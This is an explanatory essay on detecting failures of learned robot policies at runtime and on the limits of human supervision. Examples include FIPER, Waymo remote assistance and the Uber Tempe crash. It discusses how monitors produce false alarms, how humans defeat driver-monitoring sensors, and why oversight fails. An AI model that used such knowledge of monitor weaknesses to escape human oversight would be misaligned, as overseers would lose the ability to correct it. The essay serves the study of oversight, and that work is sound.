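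The remaining approach estimates distance from the training data. Comparing camera images pixel by pixel is nearly useless, since a change of lighting alters every pixel. Random network distillation gets around this with two networks. One, g, has random weights that never change. The other, f, learns to copy g's outputs on familiar observations **o**, and the score is the remaining difference:

$$s(\mathbf{o}) = \lVert f(\mathbf{o}) - g(\mathbf{o}) \rVert$$

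The score rises on unfamiliar observations because f has not been trained to copy g on them. But an unfamiliar observation is not necessarily dangerous. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a detector of this type on real robots, and the detector flagged about 60% of the successful runs.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Engineers have to decide how high a score should be before it triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from a small number of successful runs. They record the highest score in each of M runs, sort these values from lowest to highest, and use the one at position

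$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where δ is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 runs and δ = 0.05, so k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score in any of them.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1 in 20. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the probability of a false alarm at any point during a new successful run is at most δ.

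The number of runs limits how strict the guarantee can be. With ten runs, the guaranteed rate can't be lower than 1 in 11, or about 9%. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, and it doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures, because the method uses no data from failed runs.

### Failure prediction on real robots

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines a novelty score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible action sequences from the policy at each step and calculates how scattered they are. It adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. The tests used policies trained to imitate demonstrations, on three simulated tasks and two with real robots: folding a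 rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a target.

The results depended heavily on the alarm rule. These are averages over all five tasks:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
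| Either score, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Römer and colleagues set δ between 1% and 10%, but the guaranteed threshold still flagged 16% of successful runs, probably because some of the successful test runs involved altered objects or positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

For the real robots, the paper's main results give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. It was 96% for the chair, so the monitor caught at least about 92% of failures and flagged at most about 8% of successes. It was 85% for the rope, so the monitor could have missed up to about 30% of failures or flagged up to about 30% of successes. The alarms came 27% and 33% of the way through the longest possible run, leaving roughly 70% of that time for someone to act.

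These numbers are less impressive compared with those of a timer. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the monitor with a timer that uses no sensors and raises an alarm when a run has lasted unusually long. The timer scored 100% on the chair and 85% on the rope, and it matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. The timer works because a run ends when it succeeds, while a failed run continues until time runs out. In one pair of chair runs, the success ended at step 16 and the failure at step 48, so an alarm at step 24 classified both correctly.

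An alarm that late may be useless, and FIPER did better when the score also rewarded early warnings. It clearly beat the timer on the rope task, but the two were almost equal on the chair task. Li and colleagues also compared only runs still in progress a quarter of the way through, when the timer can do no better than chance. FIPER's balanced accuracy on the four tasks with enough runs was between 53% and 67%, where chance is 50%. FIPER seems to detect something besides elapsed time, but much less than the headline figures suggest. Neither group tested whether a person who responded to the alarms could have prevented the failures.

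The surgical robot tests used a stricter definition of success. Annotators marked when each failure began, and an alarm counted as a detection only if it came at or after that moment. This excluded early alarms unrelated to the failure.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If a fraction p of runs fail, and the monitor flags a fraction d of failures and f of successes, the chance that an alarm is real is

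$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a monitor catches 91% of failures and wrongly flags 35% of successes, which are FIPER's average rates. In 10,000 runs of which 1% fail, it would catch 91 of the 100 failures but also flag 3,465 of the 9,900 successes. Only one alarm in 39 would be real. At a minute per alarm, a supervisor would need 59 hours to check them all.

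If the monitor flagged only 5% of successful runs and still detected the same share of failures, about one alarm in six would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag no more than 0.9% of successful runs. If the policy then improved until only one run in 1,000 failed, more than 90% of even that monitor's alarms would be false. A better policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, and harder for the supervisor to take seriously.

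How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. A hundred false alarms for every real one may be acceptable if each makes a robot slow down for two seconds, but probably not if each summons a person.

### Google's cooling controller

The data-center controller that Gamble and Gao describe went into service without a person approving its actions. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discards low-confidence actions and any that would break the operators' limits. It sends the best remaining action to the data center, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

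Operators can leave AI control at any time, and ordinary rule-based control then takes over smoothly. Google also limited the controller to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, giving up some savings for safety. In 2018, Gamble and Gao reported average savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. They did not report how often operators left AI control or how often the automatic fallback activated.

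It is debatable whether this system used reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as RL without a public primary source confirming that it was. But Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the data-center algorithm.

Setting limits took a lot of work in their experiments on a university campus and a mixed-use building. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too, and the team had to revise them with Trane. The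 researchers had the agent predict energy use over a fixed period instead of using a discount factor, partly because facility managers found a fixed period easier to understand.

The learned controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other over three months. These savings are smaller than Google's but come from a better comparison, because the researchers improved the ordinary controller first, alternated the two controllers daily, and adjusted for weather and cooling demand. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would achieve.

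### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis act too quickly for a person to approve each action, and they have nobody on board to take the wheel. When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to a pool of remote staff. A staff member certified for that type of question answers it and then returns to the pool. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person.

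Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 cars in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports more than half a million paid rides a week. If Waymo still had 70 agents, there would now be 57 cars per agent, but it may have hired more. Keeping the February ratio with 20,000 cars would take about 465 agents on duty.

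*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often their cars ask for help. Waymo's figures imply an upper limit on how much help its agents can give. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides in February. If each answer took 30 seconds, agents working without a pause could give an average of at most three or four per ride. The cars may send more requests than that, because Waymo's letter to the senator states that the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent replies.

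The car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, which takes seconds. The typical one-way delay on the connection is 150 milliseconds to the American centers and 250 to those in the Philippines, so most of the wait is for a person to read the question and respond. This would be far too slow for avoiding a collision, which Waymo leaves entirely to the car. Tesla gives its remote staff more direct control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph if they start from a standstill.

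Waymo emphasizes that the car remains in charge and can reject a remote agent's advice. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be in charge of the driving without doing all of it. Markey's office describes a case that supports him, in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it asks factual questions because it is unsure, so it has little to check the answers against.

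A shared pool of agents also works only if the cars don't all need help at the same time. If 200 of Waymo's 4,000 cars requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need a minute to reach the last of them. Zoox, a rival, monitors how busy its staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary.

The companies also review these sessions. Waymo logs every interaction, and if an agent makes a mistake, it immediately withdraws the agent's certification until they have retrained. Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined Waymo's program in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. But Waymo declined to give Markey a list of crashes and near misses in which remote advice played a part, so outsiders can't tell how often the advice is wrong.

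## The limits of human supervision

A Waymo car can keep driving while it waits for a remote agent's answer, but the safety pilots in DARPA's dogfights had little time to intervene. Kohler reports a speed of 1,200 mph, which was probably the jets' closing speed, because they flew nose to nose and F-16s rarely dogfight faster than sound. At that closing speed, the jets were about 1.1 seconds from a collision when they were closest.

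### Which accidents a person can prevent

To prevent an accident, a person has to notice the danger, decide what to do and move, and then the machine has to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people in an automated car took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. Few takeovers are faster. A safety pilot who reacted as quickly would have 0.27 seconds left. Even if the jet instantly began a 5 g turn, it would move only 1.7 m sideways in that time, much less than its wingspan.

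Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations. In that time, the two jets would close almost 4,000 feet. Trained pilots with their hands near the controls are probably faster. They can prevent accidents that develop slowly, such as a gradual descent toward the minimum altitude, but not a collision that begins with a sudden turn at close range.

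On its fastest run, the Delft drone passed a gate every 0.75 seconds. If a person took 2.25 seconds to react, the drone would pass three more gates or hit one in that time. The person can cut the motors after a crash and ground the drone until someone finds the fault, but this only prevents later accidents.

A balloon supervisor has far more time. At a wind speed of 10 m/s, a balloon takes 83 minutes to drift the 50 km from the center of its circle to the edge. That is long enough for the supervisor to study the forecast, ask a colleague and change the balloon's course.

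### How long drivers take

Most measurements of how long people need to take over come from automated driving. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a takeover request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

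Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though only a few experiments tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, and a driver who responds slowly to a distant problem might have been able to respond faster.

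These averages probably make supervision look easier than it is. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five took place in a real car. The analysis also measured only reaction time, and a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may still steer the wrong way. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. A designer who allows exactly the average time should expect many attentive people to respond too late.

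### Watching for something rare

Takeover experiments usually last less than an hour, and participants expect something to happen. A supervisor in regular service may watch for weeks without needing to act.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could usefully keep watch. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test he used. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Participants had to report each skip. After half an hour they missed many more, and their performance did not recover during the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored it completely.

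A phone call after an hour urging participants to try harder also helped, but warning them to be especially alert while a simulated aircraft crossed a danger zone did not. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, lists interruptions, performance feedback and stimulants among the things that reduce the decline in vigilance.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more. A standard model assumes that an observer reports a signal when the evidence for it exceeds some cutoff k. If the observer's attention lapses on a fraction ℓ of occasions, and the observer then guesses "yes" with probability g, the chance of detecting a real signal is

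$$P(\text{detect}) = (1-\ell)\,\Phi(d' - k) + \ell\, g$$

Here d′ measures how well the observer can tell a signal from background noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d′ = 2, k = 1 and no lapses, the observer detects 84% of signals. If the observer becomes more reluctant to report a signal and k rises to 1.5, detection falls to 69%. Detection also falls to 69% if k stays at 1 but attention lapses 18% of the time and the observer never guesses "yes" during a lapse.

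Reluctance to raise an alarm and lapses of attention need different remedies. Regular practice signals might keep a supervisor from becoming too reluctant, while lapses call for breaks or a second person. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that reluctance and lapses explained most of the decline in vigilance in their preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in *Advances in vigilance research* that no single theory accounts for the decline, and point to new evidence that interest and motivation matter.

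The decline is not universal. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to judge columns of three-digit readings, a task closer to watching instruments. Lapses became more common, but people also got better at estimating the average reading, and overall performance changed little. However, one trial in five contained a signal. Faults that frequent would keep a supervisor alert, but an agent in service would have them less often.

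A similar problem occurs in real cars. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarizes an experiment in which people drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Their vigilance declined more when they used partial automation than when they drove themselves, and how much more depended on the car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

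| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", with no collision predicted | Looking down |
| 1.5 | System plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
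| 1.2 | System predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the system | Turns the wheel |

Uber's self-driving car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object, so it kept losing track of her movement across the road. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and the operators encountered them routinely.

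Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might have made the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. It could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². Reaching that maximum takes 1.4 seconds, so when the system predicted a collision, it was already too late to reach full braking, even without the suppression.

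The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber turned off whenever its system was driving. The two systems used the same radar frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With its braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test center found that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly.

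The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car was 74 m from the pedestrian when it came out of a curve and she was plainly in view. A driver who took the average 2.25 seconds to start braking would have had about 30 m left, and stopping from 44 mph takes about 21 m.

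A person could therefore probably have prevented this crash, but only by watching the road, because the system gave no signal when it suppressed braking and its only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an attentive operator would have had to use some of those few seconds to decide whether the car was about to brake by itself.

### Why reliable automation invites neglect

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. She had supervised it 73 times herself, and each uneventful trip was further evidence that she could look away safely.

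Uber had also removed a safeguard against this, the second operator in each car. Until the fall of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other took notes. After a tablet made note-taking simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB listed these decisions and the company's poor safety culture among the factors that contributed to the crash.

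*The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* describes proposals to let one airline pilot fly alone during cruise, or for a whole flight. That pilot would supervise the automation continuously, with no second pilot in the cockpit to notice if their attention lapsed.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the replies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

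Automation makes it harder for people both to monitor a system and to take over from it. People monitor poorly when little happens. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or from more data, the person can't check each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Taking over requires skills that an operator who seldom uses the controls gets little chance to practice. It also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has gone wrong. An operator who has only been watching lacks the knowledge of recent events that comes from controlling the process by hand, and must first work out what is happening.

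Good feedback control can also hide a fault. For example, an autopilot may compensate for ice on a wing until it reaches the limit of its control authority, then return control to the pilot when the aircraft is already close to stalling. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Air France flight 447 illustrates several of her points. In 2009, ice blocked the Airbus's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot repeatedly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The crew had more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, far longer than any takeover time in the driving experiments, but they never recognized the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

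The evidence on skill loss is mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of relying on automation, but they had more trouble tracking their position without the navigation computer and recognizing instrument failures. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Practice matters, but a supervisor may lose the ability to diagnose a problem sooner than the ability to steer.

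Airline flying became much safer while cockpits became more automated. This is a good argument against removing the automation, though better engines, radar and training also contributed. The safety gain is compatible with Bainbridge's point that automation changes what people need to be good at.

Another answer, suggested by Bainbridge, is for operators to keep in practice by taking manual control for a short period in every shift. That would suit a cooling plant or a balloon, but not the Delft drone, because nobody can control its motors by hand.

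Designers can also let a backup controller or safety filter act when a person would have too little time to take over. This solves the timing problem for the failures these systems cover. People must still handle the rest, which are likely to be rarer and stranger, so they will have even less practice at taking over.

### Attempts to help supervisors

Breaks have the longest record of success in sustaining attention, though mostly in laboratory tasks. Feedback also works in laboratory tasks. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that, in an 18-minute test, participants' ability to distinguish signals fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. A supervisor of a reliable agent gets almost no natural feedback because the agent rarely fails. An employer could insert artificial faults to provide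 feedback, as long as supervisors could not mistake a real fault for a test.

Alerts shorten takeover times, but only when the system detects that it is failing. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts cut takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 65% reduction. The size of the benefit seems uncertain.

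Monitoring the driver's eyes is the main safeguard in new partially automated cars. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this monitoring with 45 people who each made five 25-minute drives in a simulator. The system warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. For some drivers, the automation handled everything until it eventually failed without warning. Others also met situations the automation could not handle, which it announced 4 seconds in advance.

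Drivers who had experienced these announced limits kept a better watch and intervened better. But even with the eye monitoring, Nkusi and colleagues still found an "alarming" number of critical responses to the unannounced failures. This suggests that supervisors need to experience an agent's limits, not just hear about them in training.

The Tempe crash shows how much the time limits in such a monitor matter. The operator's last look down lasted about 5 seconds, so a 5-second limit would have triggered a warning only about a second before impact. The cumulative limit would probably have triggered one much earlier, since she looked down for an average of 10 seconds in every 30. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor within seconds, and put a second person back in the car.

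Other monitors are easier to fool. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can place an object on the steering wheel to defeat sensors that detect hands. Eye tracking can miss distraction because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. In tests reported in a special issue, four algorithms for detecting distraction were only about 50% accurate when drivers were not distracted, and one fell to 30% when they were highly distracted.

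DARPA's dogfighting program tried to measure pilots' trust in AI directly. In flights it described in 2021, a pilot in the back seat of an L-29 training jet managed a simulated battle on a screen. A safety pilot in front carried out an AI's commands, so that the AI seemed to be flying. Researchers recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses and tracked where the pilot looked. A pilot who often looked up from the screen to check the aircraft presumably trusted the AI less.

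This is more informative than a questionnaire because it measures what pilots do, but it doesn't measure how much trust the agent deserves. By the same measure, the Tempe operator would have appeared to trust Uber's system a great deal. The measurements are useful for safety only when compared with the agent's failure rate and with how well each pilot catches failures.

Explanations have the weakest support. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI's recommendations on text and reasoning problems, with or without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those tasks had no physical deadline. A safety pilot with a second or two to act has even less chance to judge an explanation, so explanations are probably more useful before or after a flight.

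### Failures that nobody listed

Human supervisors are still valuable because they can recognize a bad situation that nobody described in advance, as the managers of the cooling plants could. A safety filter enforces only the limits that someone wrote down.

Aviation provides stronger evidence. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent bursts of false data to the flight computers, in a pattern the designers had not foreseen. The computers twice pitched the aircraft sharply downward. The crew regained control and diverted to a nearby airfield. More than 100 people were injured, but all 315 on board survived.

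Famous rescues by pilots are a biased sample, just like famous pilot errors. A working group of US regulators and industry reported in 2013 that crews deal with a malfunction on about one normal flight in five. Accident statistics therefore greatly undercount what pilots contribute, because a problem that the crew solves rarely leads to an investigation. Most of these malfunctions are minor and have a checklist, though, so they do not show that people can handle every problem.

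Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In one, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and hit a parked car. In a simple count, this is a crash caused by a human, although the swerve may well have prevented a head-on collision.

The Qantas crew had altitude to spare, controls that still worked and a view outside that did not depend on the faulty data. Supervisors of a balloon fleet have even more time but rely almost entirely on the balloons' own instruments. The supervisor of a racing drone can see it directly but has no time to act on that information. Human judgment is most valuable when the supervisor has both enough time and a source of information separate from the system's own sensors, and designers can often provide more of either.

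### Responsibility without control

The law often assumes that a supervisor can step in. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* explains that the law requires drivers of partially automated cars to be able to control them at all times, even during a malfunction, and questions whether drivers can do this.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

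The Tempe crash only partly fits this description. The operator had time to act, and she was breaking a company rule against using a phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, although the company had turned off the car's emergency braking, suppressed its own system's braking and removed the second operator.

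If she had been watching the road but waiting for the alarm, she would have had 0.2 seconds to react. No one could reasonably blame a person for failing to act in that time. The same is true of a safety pilot when an agent turns toward another jet that is half a second away, or of anyone supervising a racing drone as it flies between gates.

Any fair judgment of a supervisor's responsibility has to start from the time and information the supervisor had. Before a machine goes into service, its designers could measure how long trained supervisors, including the slowest and those several hours into a shift, take to catch realistic, unannounced failures. If the machine does harm in less time than that, the people who chose its speed, limits and automatic protections are responsible for preventing it.
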